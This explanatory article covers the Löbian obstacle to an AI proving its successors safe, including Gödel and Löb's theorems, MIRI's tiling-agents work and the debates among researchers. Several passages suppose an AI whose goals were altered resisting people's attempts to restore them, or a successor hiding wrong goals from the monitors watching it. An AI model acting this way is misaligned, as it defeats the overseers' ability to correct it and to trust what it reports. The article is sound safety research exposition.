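# Auditable self-modification and the Löbian obstacle: can an AI justifiably trust its successors?

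## What does it mean for an AI to trust its successor, and for people to audit it?

Self-modification is a change that a program makes to its own code. A capable AI could make large changes, such as to how it chooses actions, how it learns, or how it decides which further changes to allow. The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty that researchers met when they tried to use mathematical logic to specify when an AI would be justified in making such a change. It is named after the logician Martin Löb, who proved a theorem about what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs.

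Much of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2001, according to Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, and studied there how an AI could keep stable preferences while rewriting its source code. He posed the problem in a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, and Benja Fallenstein worked on a toy version in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012). In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which gave the problem its usual form.

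### Rewriting oneself as choosing a replacement

A pharmacist who is about to retire must choose who takes over her shop. She can't review every prescription her successor will ever fill, but she can look into his training and the rules he works by, such as always checking a drug against the patient's other medicines before handing it over. She also has to consider how he will choose his own successor, because if he picks someone careless, his own caution will only have delayed the harm.

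Now suppose that instead of retiring, she is about to take a course that will change how she thinks about medicines. On Monday the person behind her counter will have new habits. Having the same name doesn't settle whether the shop is in good hands, so she would want to know the same things as before.

An AI is in this position more literally. It can overwrite its own memory with a new program, or start the new program on a second machine and switch itself off, with much the same result for everyone else. So the literature uses "parent" for the agent that builds or rewrites (A1 in formulas) and "successor" for the agent that results (A0). Self-modification is the case where the successor replaces the parent. One argument for treating self-modification and building a separate successor alike, from the discussion under Fallenstein's post, is that a special rule for "modify self" would not cover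 a copy that the AI assembled from transistors in its surroundings.

Fallenstein's toy version is a game in which the player starts with a score of one. In each round, an opponent shows the player a computer program, and the player may take the winnings and stop, double the score, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, the program just shown makes the player's next choice. The opponent wants the player to self-destruct, so the player should accept only programs that don't self-destruct and that accept only programs that don't self-destruct, and so on. The game is only about whether a rewrite is safe, which depends on every later rewrite too. It leaves out any comparison of how much good the old and new versions would do.

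The player could work out in advance everything the new program will do only if the program is no cleverer than the player. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a parent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The parent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor in general terms, as the pharmacist does when she checks rules instead of prescriptions.

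### What an audit would check

Auditable self-modification is a change to an AI's own program whose effect on its goals and safety can be checked before the change takes effect, on grounds that are open to inspection. Checking the change beforehand is the most demanding of these requirements.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes systems in which a proposer (a person, a language model or a search procedure) suggests a change and supplies evidence for it, and a small trusted gate checks the evidence. Its small working example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose own rule for applying functions can be changed. One proposal made numbers act as multipliers, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It came with a proof that the change only added to what the interpreter already did, and the gate verified the proof and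 accepted the change. Another proposal would have doubled every numerical result. No such proof exists for it, and the gate rejected it before it could take effect. This is auditing in the full sense of the definition, but of a modest property, since it is far easier to write down the requirement that old results stay the same than the requirement that the goals do.

Keeping records is a weaker kind of auditing. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) treats self-modification as dangerous because it is normally invisible and irreversible, and proposes logging every change to an agent's rules as an event, so that people can replay a run or undo the change. People can also test a change before adopting it by copying the run, applying the change to the copy, and comparing the outcomes, but this only shows how the copy behaved in the runs they tried. The paper neither builds nor measures a self-improving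 agent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls for a signed, append-only log, and also for every modified version to remain checkable in the same way as the version before it. The second requirement is harder to meet and brings back the problem of Fallenstein's game, because the property has to survive the whole line of successors.

Three questions are easy to run together here:

- Is the successor safe?
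- Can the parent justify believing that it is?
- Can people inspect the justification?

The answers can differ. A successor may never do harm even though nobody, including its parent, has an argument that shows this. A parent may have excellent grounds for trusting its successor that exist only as billions of learned numbers, which no person can read as an argument. And people may read a justification, find no mistake in it, and still get a successor they didn't want. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a harmless example of this last case, in which a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. Checking the proof would not reveal the fault, because the fault is in the statement.

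The Löbian obstacle concerns the parent's grounds for trusting its successor. A successor may be entirely safe even if the parent cannot approve it, and people, who aren't confined to the parent's axioms, may have good reasons to approve it.

"Trust" also has a narrow meaning in this literature. For agents that share the same axioms, *Tiling Agents*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this work appeared, equates trust with being able to prove formally that a later agent's conclusions will be true. (An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, generation after generation.) MIRI doubted that real agents would act on formal proofs alone, but used proof as the best available model of general reasoning about a successor. Explaining what goes wrong with proof requires a few ideas from logic.

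### Theories, proofs and sentences about proofs

A theory, in the logician's sense, is a fixed set of axioms together with rules for drawing conclusions. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines. The usual example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two of its axioms govern addition. Writing S(m) for the number after m, they are:

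n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

These are enough to prove that 2 + 1 = 3. Since 1 is S(0), 2 + 1 is 2 + S(0). That equals S(2 + 0) by the second axiom, which equals S(2) by the first, and S(2) is 3. PA also includes induction. If 0 has some property, and the number after n has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it. We can use induction to prove results about every number at once, such as 0 + n = n.

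Logicians write PA ⊢ φ for "there is a proof of φ in PA", where φ stands for any sentence. For example, PA ⊢ 2 + 1 = 3. As Levine explains, this is a statement about PA made from outside it. Kurt Gödel found a way to make the same statement inside PA, whose sentences appear to be only about numbers. He gave each symbol a code number, so that a whole proof, which is a finite string of symbols, could be encoded as a single number. Checking whether a number p encodes a correct proof of φ is then a calculation, like checking whether 7 divides 91. The sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of φ" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians call it a provability statement and abbreviate it as □φ.

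For example, □(2 + 1 = 3) is true, because writing out the short proof above in full and encoding it gives the required number. But □(3 × 5 = 35) is false if PA is as reliable as mathematicians generally believe.

That proviso can mean two things. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Add the axiom 2 + 1 = 4 to PA and consistency is gone, since the new theory proves 3 = 4 and, after subtracting 3 from both sides, 0 = 1, which PA refutes. Within PA, the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1", expresses PA's consistency. (The sign ¬ means "not".)

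Soundness is the stronger property that everything the theory proves is true. A theory whose only axiom is "there is a largest number" is consistent, because the axiom is true of the page numbers in a book. But it is unsound as a theory of the whole numbers, because there is no largest whole number.

PA has no single sentence saying that all its theorems are true. It does have a separate sentence for each φ:

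□φ → φ

or "if φ is provable, then φ". The collection of all these sentences is the soundness schema, and accepting it amounts to trusting the theory. Some instances are trivial. PA proves "if 2 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 2 + 1 = 3", because it proves 2 + 1 = 3 anyway. The instance for 0 = 1 is another way of stating consistency: given that 0 is not 1, it holds only if 0 = 1 has no proof.

The useful instances of □φ → φ are those where nobody yet knows whether φ is true. For example, φ could be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a reliable machine has found a proof of φ in PA, we would like to conclude that φ is true, and that step uses □φ → φ.

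### One proof, or any proof at all

Promising to sign every sum a colleague may ever produce is different from checking one they have already written out, even if the colleague is very good at sums.

In PA, there is an exact difference between checking proofs one at a time and trusting all of them. For any particular number p, PA proves the sentence "if p encodes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does encode a proof of φ, PA proves φ by the steps p encodes. If it doesn't, a finite calculation in PA shows that the if-part is false. The sentence □φ → φ covers all values of p together, including those nobody has looked at, and proving each case separately does not prove it.

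A parent AI needs to accept its successor's proofs in general, not only case by case. According to a comment under the LessWrong post *AI reflection problem*, the original AI can confirm any given proof its modified self produces, but to justify the modification it must know beforehand that every such proof will be good.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adapts an example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that shows how odd the gap can be between knowing that a sentence is provable and accepting the sentence itself. A machine may perform an action only after it has verified a particular sentence. To save time, it builds an assistant that reasons in exactly the same theory, and tells the assistant to report when it has a proof. When the assistant reports one, the machine knows that the sentence is provable, but it can't infer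 the sentence from that, so it can't act. The assistant has saved it the search for a proof, but the machine must still fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows how the check will come out.

### What Gödel and Löb proved

Two theorems prevent us from repairing this by finding a theory that proves its own soundness schema. Both apply to any theory T that includes PA and whose axioms a computer can list, where □ now means provability in T.

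Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that if T is consistent, T does not prove its own consistency. In symbols:

if T ⊬ 0 = 1, then T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1)

where ⊬ means "does not prove".

Löb's theorem covers every sentence φ:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

In words, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The converse also holds, since a theory that proves φ also proves "if ψ, then φ" for every sentence ψ. So T proves exactly those instances of its soundness schema whose conclusions it can prove without them. For example, PA proves the instance for 2 + 1 = 3. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove the instance for 3 × 5 = 35, even though "if PA proves that 3 × 5 = 35, then 3 × 5 = 35" is true because its if-part is false. PA proves the instance for Goldbach's conjecture only if it also proves the conjecture.

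Gödel's theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0 = 1, as Levine notes. If T proved ¬□(0 = 1), it would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because an implication with a false premise is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1.

The theorems limit what PA can prove about itself. They are not evidence that PA is unsound, and people may believe in its soundness on other grounds.

Fallenstein (2013), in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, uses a story to show what the restriction prevents. A young mathematician is certain of a theorem because her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does, is certain of it. The advisor trusted her own advisor in the same way, and because history in this story has no beginning, the chain goes back forever. Each mathematician has carefully checked that the previous one uses the same standards of proof, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.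 Fallenstein concludes that it's fine to accept a result on the word of a reasoner like oneself, as long as a finite number of steps leads back to someone who proved it.

One way to guarantee a finite chain is to let each theory accept only the proofs of a weaker one. In Fallenstein's 2012 post, PA(0) is ordinary PA, and PA(1) is PA together with every sentence of the form "if PA(0) proves φ, then φ". PA(1) therefore proves the whole soundness schema for PA, but it doesn't prove its own, because Löb's theorem also applies to PA(1). Proving the schema for PA(1) requires PA(2), and so on, with each theory accepting everything that the theories below it prove.

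## Why was proof thought necessary before an AI changed itself?

Limits on what a theory can prove about its own proofs matter to an AI only if it needs proofs before it changes itself. That is a stricter standard than people usually apply. Software companies release updates after testing them, and the retiring pharmacist would probably accept good references and a trial week. Researchers asked more of a self-modifying AI because it might make many changes, and a single bad one could have serious consequences.

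### From many changes to the need for proof

The argument starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. An AI as good as people at AI research could improve itself, including its skill at AI research, until it far surpassed them. In the interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Fallenstein said she wanted a reasonable chance that such an AI would still have the same goals after billions of rewrites.

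If a rewrite damages the AI's route planner, the AI still has the goal of reaching its destination, so it has a reason to find and repair the fault. A mistake in its goals doesn't get repaired this way. Suppose a rewrite changes the AI's goal to calculating as many digits of π as possible, Fallenstein's example of a goal that only sounds harmless. The new version will judge the next rewrite by how many digits it yields. It has no reason to restore the old goal and some reason to stop people from restoring it.

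Testing the new version first, the ordinary way to catch such a mistake, would not be enough. An early rewrite must keep having good effects after the AI's descendants have become far cleverer and, in Fallenstein's picture, have spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having the descendants' computing power. People, or the AI itself, would instead have to reason in general terms about situations they can't yet create, and that reasoning would have to be extremely reliable. The only way Fallenstein knew to make it that reliable was to prove theorems and have a computer check the proofs.

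### How small the risk would have to be

Let p be the chance that any one change damages the goals, and suppose that each change succeeds or fails independently of the others, like separate rolls of a die. The chance that n changes all succeed is then

(1 − p)^n

which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. With a billion changes and a one-in-a-billion chance of failure each time, np is 1, and the AI keeps its goals with probability e^(−1), or about 37%. If the chance of failure is one in a million, np is 1,000 and success is practically impossible. For a 99% chance of success, np has to be about 0.01. With a billion changes, that makes p about 10^−11, or one in 100 billion, which is the figure Fallenstein gave.

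| Number of changes | Largest risk per change for a 99% chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 100 billion |

Trials won't establish the figure in the last row. It would take about 300 billion of them without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was that low, and each trial would have to show how a rewrite turned out in the long run.

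### When failures come together

The calculation depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose each of a billion changes has a 1% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, some changes will almost certainly fail. But suppose the same program checks every change, and there is a 1% chance that this program is faulty. If nothing else can go wrong, each change still has a 1% chance of failure, but the chance that all billion succeed is 99%.

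MIRI wanted proof for much the same reason. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, the point was to keep each change from adding a significant new risk. If the axioms are true, the billionth correct proof is as trustworthy as the first. Any danger from a false axiom would be there from the beginning, so people could concentrate their checking on the axioms.

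Proof wouldn't remove every risk because, as Fallenstein pointed out, a cosmic ray can flip a transistor during a calculation. She would have the AI prove how a program behaves on an ideal computer, then use error correction and ordinary probability to account for hardware errors on a real one.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, thought there were other ways to make failures correlated. He would first try a martingale, a quantity that on average neither rises nor falls from one step to the next, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose researchers could give the AI a danger score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that its goals have been lost. The score starts at 0.01, and no change raises it on average. By a theorem of probability, the chance that the score ever reaches 1 is then at most 1%, however many changes the AI makes. Individual changes can be fairly risky,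 as long as a possible rise in the score is balanced by a possible fall.

Fallenstein agreed that this was a more flexible answer to how much risk each change could carry. But she replied that most changes would still have to be very safe, and that the AI would still need some way of knowing they were. The martingale describes what a safe sequence of changes would look like, but not how to measure the danger score.

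### Schmidhuber's rule

The idea of self-improving AI came before the demand for proof. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) listed recursive self-improvement as one of the main advantages that AIs might have over evolved minds. He argued that evolution can't plan ahead, whereas even a primitive general intelligence can become a tool for building a better one.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, made proof the condition for a rewrite in his design for a "Gödel machine", which he proposed in 2003. The machine works on its task while another part of it searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go. The machine may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it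 has proved a statement of this form:

expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of keeping the old code and searching further

The right-hand side includes whatever the machine might gain by waiting. Suppose it finds a rewrite that would make it 5% faster but would also delete the routine it needs to find a much larger improvement tomorrow. The rewrite is better than doing nothing, but the machine should reject it because searching further has higher expected utility.

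The rule also gives the goals some protection. The machine judges the new code by its present utility function, so code that pursued something else would normally score badly. But to prove the inequality, the machine has to establish what the new code will do, possibly including what it will later prove and rewrite. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* also describes Schmidhuber's criterion as underspecified for agents with limited computing power. (The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 keeps the name but replaces the proofs with tests.)

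### A chip, and what it leaves open

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could point to a large, practical project in which engineers had relied on proof. Intel used formal verification, or computer-checked proof, on the execution cluster of its Core i7 processor, the part that carries out the chip's elementary instructions. The work took about twenty person-years.

Proof was attractive partly because it can cover more cases than anyone could test. An instruction that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3 × 10^38, but a proof can cover every pair at once, just as induction covers every whole number. MIRI also expected an AI's early changes to itself to happen inside a chip, which is much more predictable than the outside world.

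But Intel's engineers knew exactly what they had to prove, because the correct output of an addition is the sum. Nobody has a comparable definition of "this program still has good goals". The chip is good evidence that proof can replace testing for a complicated object with an exact specification, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for an AI's goals.

Muehlhauser raised a separate difficulty with Fallenstein. As he understood it, formal verification scales very badly, both in computing time and in the human labour of writing specifications. She answered that future AIs would be better at such work than people and wouldn't tire of its tedious steps. She also thought designers could build an AI whose hunches about why code works, unlike human hunches, were easy to turn into proofs. This was a prediction about machines that didn't exist, and it assumed that people would design the AI's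 way of thinking from scratch. MIRI did want developers to build safety in from the start, as engineers do with auto-pilot software, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

Fallenstein's AI would have proved less about some parts of itself than about others. For a component that recognises images, it might prove only that the program always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that it works under assumptions that have held up in experience, because an AI can recover from misreading an image. But she didn't think experience alone would be good enough for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

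### Could a careful person do it without proofs?

People change all the time without proving anything, and most don't become evil. Muehlhauser made a similar point to Fallenstein, saying that someone might feel he could make a long series of changes to his own mind and keep his values if he had enough time to think about each step.

She thought this person would underestimate how large the changes could be. Someone may go from committed environmentalism to thinking it misguided, but people don't come to believe that morality requires every household tool to be triangular. A person's brain works in much the same way before and after a change of mind, whereas a self-improving AI might alter its basic design more than evolution has altered ours in the past five million years. Everyday changes of mind are therefore poor evidence about what would happen to its goals.

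In a later online exchange with Steinhardt, Fallenstein made the case more precise. She asked him to imagine a whole-brain emulation of himself, a computer program that reproduces his brain closely enough to think as he does. The emulation wants to become superintelligent, keep its values and save the world. It tries to make billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

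Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either make the billion changes and fail, or never make them. It might fail by ending up with very different values or by ceasing to work. It might hold back if it thought hard about how much confidence it needed and realised that ordinary reasoning couldn't provide that much. She said she would worry less about the Löbian obstacle if someone made a convincing case that ordinary reasoning offered a safe route.

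Steinhardt didn't think the emulation captured their disagreement well. He thought MIRI's argument was too abstract, and that concrete examples from his own work on AI and program verification suggested the opposite. Suppose an AI is considering replacing the routine that chooses its actions, and needs to check that from some point on the new routine will always do better than the old one. This may be impossible to determine for an arbitrary replacement, but the AI can pick one that is easy to analyse. It could sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, list which groups might lead to which others, and check all the routes. Steinhardt pointed out that such methods had been very successful on fairly complex systems.

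Fallenstein replied that these methods follow what one particular program does. In MIRI's problem, the AI writes a program that writes another program, and so on for perhaps a million generations. The first AI can't list the routes a much cleverer descendant might take, so it has to argue that the program it writes will reason correctly about the programs that program writes in turn. Löb's theorem obstructs this kind of argument.

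By the end, their disagreement was clearer. Fallenstein suggested that Steinhardt took human reasoning as a sign that another kind of reasoning exists, closer to ours than to formal logic, that is safe enough for self-modification and not subject to Löb's theorem. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, with some hedges. Fallenstein thought such reasoning was possible but not very likely, and she didn't see how anyone would find it. Neither could give an example that settled the matter.

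Her thought experiment is also less alarming than it first appears, because in the second result the emulation keeps its values and just improves less than it had hoped. An AI would then need proof to change quickly and often, but might not need it if it were willing to change slowly.

### Leaving the problem to the AI

Paul Christiano had helped refine the results of the 2013 paper at a MIRI workshop, but he doubted that the problem needed solving in advance. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on the website Arbital, he argues that an AI that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do would make the choice we want about whether to build a successor. It would estimate how good or bad the successor would be, just as it would estimate the strength of a bridge, without systematically guessing too high or too low. It would then weigh the risk against the benefit.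 If the job called for a very reliable design, an AI with human-level ability would be as good as people at producing one.

Christiano also objected to the figure of billions of changes. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply an AI's abilities by 1.3^10, which is more than 13. By then the AI is so much better at designing AIs that its earlier work on the problem is obsolete. He concluded that the relevant number of changes was in the tens at most. The AI could collect small changes until together they were worth 30%. In the meantime it would work at no less than 1/1.3 of the speed it could have had, a loss of less than a quarter.

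With ten changes, a 99% chance that all succeed allows a risk of about one in 1,000 per change, which is 100 million times more lenient than Fallenstein's figure. But calling a million small changes one change doesn't make them safe. Christiano answered that related changes tend to fail together, and that ordinary software updates, which also contain many small features, fail far less often than they would if each feature's risk were independent.

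He also questioned whether errors would be permanent. An AI can keep its previous version running to watch the new one. Suppose that one change in 1,000 damages the goals, and that the old version misses one such error in 1,000. The chance of lasting damage is then one in a million per change. But this assumes that the damage doesn't make detection less likely, and a successor with the wrong goals may have a reason to hide them. Christiano considered such errors the biggest concern. He thought them much rarer than ordinary bugs, because a change would have to subtly alter the program's goals while leaving it working almost exactly as intended. Designers could also monitor the successor's calculations, including any about whether to deceive them.

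Another worry is that a first AI could pass on its standards of reasoning as well as its goals. If its designers left out some valid way of reasoning, the AI might regard it as a mistake and build successors that did the same. Christiano expected an effective AI to recover, because it would come to accept whatever patterns of reasoning led to correct predictions.

MIRI's side replied that people manage to reason about their own future behaviour, but evolution never needed them to do it with extreme reliability, so a project could reach human-level AI without solving the problem that MIRI cared about. Fallenstein also feared that if researchers waited until they knew how such an AI would work, they might not have enough time left before the intelligence explosion. Christiano had granted that an AI might rightly refuse risky changes and so fall behind less careful competitors, but he thought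 that working out the answer in advance would save little time.

His argument shows that an AI with our values and sound judgment wouldn't need MIRI to tell it how careful to be. But it assumes that people can build such an AI, and that the AI's judgment stays sound when its successor is much cleverer than it is.

The law professor Peter Salib (2026) went further in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He suggested that an AI might refuse to improve itself at all, because the reasons people have to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear its own more capable successor. He allowed that an AI might learn to improve itself before it could recognise this danger, or might find a way to make the successor safe. On a Lawfare podcast, he said he expected self-improvement to be somewhat less dangerous than usually supposed if AIs recognised the danger before they could improve themselves.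 But an AI that holds back for this reason is protecting its own goals, which may not be the goals people wanted it to have.

### What the 2013 paper claimed

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff didn't present the difficulty they described as something that would soon stop AI research. In the online discussion of their paper, a commenter defending it said the paper shouldn't be read as a claim that the difficulty "will block AI". Fallenstein likewise called proof a toy model.

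Researchers studied the toy model anyway because it was simple enough to show exactly where an argument failed. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* compares it to chess. It's easy to describe a program that would play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, given unlimited computing power. That description is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion, but someone who couldn't give even the description would be confused about chess and have no hope of building a program that played well on a real machine. The post admits that nobody can be certain self-modifying AI is like chess in this respect.

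## How does Löb's theorem stop an agent from trusting an equally strong successor?

A small task shows the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described. Two registers, memory cells that each hold one whole number, start at 0. The agent's goal, G, is to make the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Putting 2 in one register and 6 in the other achieves this and earns $20. Leaving both at 0 is the default outcome, written ∅, which earns and costs nothing. Any other result costs $1000, so an answer is worth trying only if the agent is more than 98% sure of it.

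An agent can do this task itself by proving in its theory, T, that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and then setting the registers. Suppose instead that a parent, A1, wants to build a successor, A0, to do the task. A0 also reasons in T, and it changes the registers only after proving in T that the change achieves G. A1 now has to prove that building A0 is safe.

### What the parent can learn from the code

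A1 could solve the equations, work out that A0 will choose 2 and 6, and approve A0 for that reason. But a parent can't predict a much cleverer successor in this way, so A1 has to approve A0 without knowing what A0 will do.

Suppose A0's code sends every proposed change through a proof checker, and the registers can't change until the checker accepts a proof. By reading this code, A1 can still prove that A0 takes an action only if it has a correct proof in T that the action achieves G.

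This doesn't show that A0 will achieve G, because A0 might never find a proof. If the product had to be 13 instead of 12, no pair of whole numbers would work, and A0 would search in vain. A1 hasn't solved the equations, so it can't tell whether they have a solution. The most it can hope to prove is that building A0 leads either to G or to ∅. If A1's own rule permitted only actions that provably achieve G, it could never build A0. Its rule has to be more lenient:

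take an action only after proving that the action leads to G or ∅

A1 has to prove that it won't lose $1000. The rule also permits building a successor that does nothing, so A1 needs another way to choose among the permitted actions, such as guessing which is most likely to earn $20. The guess can be unreliable, because a wrong one only means earning nothing.

If A0 is to build successors of its own, it needs the lenient rule too. Write Safe(a) for "action a leads to G or ∅". A1's argument for building A0 then goes like this, where a is any action that A0 might take:

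1. If A0 takes action a, then A0 has found a proof of Safe(a) in T.
2. So T proves Safe(a). In symbols, □Safe(a).
3. If T proves Safe(a), then Safe(a) is true. In symbols, □Safe(a) → Safe(a).
4. So a leads to G or ∅.
5. If A0 takes no action, both registers stay at 0, which is ∅.
6. So building A0 leads to G or ∅.

**Line 3 is the step that fails, because of Löb's theorem.** Lines 1, 2 and 5 come from reading A0's code, and lines 4 and 6 follow by ordinary logic. But line 3 is an instance of the soundness schema for T, and A1 has to prove it in T. By Löb's theorem, A1 can do so only for actions that T already proves safe.

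That is no problem for the action "set the registers to 2 and 6". But A1 doesn't know which action A0 will choose, so it needs line 3 for all of them. Setting the registers to 3 and 5 isn't safe, because they add up to 8 but multiply to 15. Line 3 therefore holds for this action only if T has no proof that it is safe. Such a proof would amount to a proof that 15 = 12. An inconsistent T would contain one, because everything follows from a contradiction. To establish line 3 for 3 and 5, A1 would therefore have to prove in T that T is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules that out.

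The obstacle for A1 is the very remote possibility that A0 finds a formally correct proof in T that 3 × 5 = 12, acts on it and loses $1000. If T is PA, hardly any mathematician expects such a proof to exist, but A1 can't show in PA that none exists.

### If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists

The proof of Löb's theorem resembles a well-known paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it says holds, so if it is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we are supposing it is true, Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

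PA can't express this sentence, because none of its formulas means "true" for all of its own sentences. But it can express "provable", so it has a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then Santa Claus exists". (Gödel's coding lets a sentence refer to itself, much as a programmer can write a program that prints its own code.) With "provable" in place of "true", the argument shows only that if L is provable, then "Santa Claus exists" is provable too. To conclude that he exists, we also need to know that "Santa Claus exists" is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem describes what happens when a theory proves that missing step.

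Löb arrived at the theorem by way of a question from another logician, Leon Henkin. Gödel had studied a sentence that says "I am not provable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that say "I am provable", and Löb answered three years later that PA proves all of them. In the same paper Löb set out three facts about provability, which are all that the proof needs apart from the sentence L:

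- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can check the proof by calculation.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact again, this time proved inside T.

Now let φ be any sentence for which T proves □φ → φ, and let L be a sentence for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). (The sign ↔ means "if and only if".) T can then prove each of these lines:

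1. L → (□L → φ), because that is what L says.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by the first fact.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by the second fact.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by the second fact again.
5. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is what L says.
10. □L, by the first fact, since T has just proved L.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

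The first six lines hold for every φ, true or false. Only line 7 depends on the assumption, and it is the same kind of statement as line 3 of A1's argument. If T proved such a statement for setting the registers to 3 and 5, T could prove in four more lines that this action is safe.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If B is the sentence "B is provable in T", then T proves B ↔ □B. In particular, T proves □B → B, so by Löb's theorem T proves B.

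### Other forms of the same difficulty

The three facts don't mention numbers, so the proof also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies it to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use. If □φ means "the agent knows φ", these logics contain the same three facts, along with the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, which is line 7 for every φ. If we allow the agent to think about sentences like L, it knows everything, including contradictions. For belief, the same result follows from assuming only that the agent never believes a contradiction, because this is line 7 with a contradiction in place of φ.

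The obstacle also arises for agents whose goals aren't all-or-nothing. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version in which outcomes have expected utilities and the agent has a fallback action. An untrusted part of the agent may suggest another action, but it has to attach a proof in T that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's, and a trusted part checks the proof. In the register task, the fallback would be to leave both registers at 0.

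The designers can easily argue that this agent never does worse than its fallback. It either takes the fallback or has a proof in T that its choice is at least as good, and the designers believe what T proves. The agent can't use the same argument about a successor with the same design, because T can't prove in general that what T proves about the successor's actions is true. If it did, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. In the register task, for example, T would prove that setting the registers to 3 and 5 is at least as good as leaving them alone.

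The designers also can't fix this by adding the missing step to T. As Fallenstein and Soares explain, a theory can have its own soundness schema among its axioms. But line 7 then holds for every φ, so the theory proves every sentence. An A1 that used this theory could approve A0, but it could equally well approve 3 and 5.

### A chain of weaker successors

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the obstacle as "forbidding full certification of a structural successor". This is too broad, because A1 can complete its argument if A0 reasons in a weaker theory.

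PA+1 is PA with one more axiom for each property φ of numbers:

for every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)

This is stronger than the theory Fallenstein called PA(1), which has a separate axiom for each sentence. A1 needs the "every n" version because it has to reason about all of A0's possible actions at once, and it can number them. PA+2 adds the corresponding axioms for PA+1, and so on.

An agent that uses PA+3 can approve a successor that uses PA+2, which can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA. The chain stops after these three successors because an agent that uses PA can't approve another that uses PA. (PA can prove the soundness of some of its own parts, such as versions with more limited induction, but a successor that used one of these would be weaker still.) Fallenstein and Soares built the same kind of chain on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An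 agent that starts seven levels above ZFC can rewrite itself seven times, but they didn't consider this much of a solution.

Designers could start the countdown higher. PA+1,000,000 allows a million rewrites, and if Christiano is right that an AI needs tens of major changes at most, PA+100 would be more than enough, so the countdown might never matter in practice. But every successor would still have weaker mathematics than its parent, even though the rewrite was meant to improve the agent. The last agent in the chain would also have to stop rewriting itself or rewrite itself without this kind of proof.

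### Starting from infinity

Perhaps the agent could avoid running out of levels by starting from an infinite one. Infinite levels can be numbered with ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers with ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on. PA+ω has the axioms of PA+n for every whole number n, so it proves the soundness schema for each of these theories.

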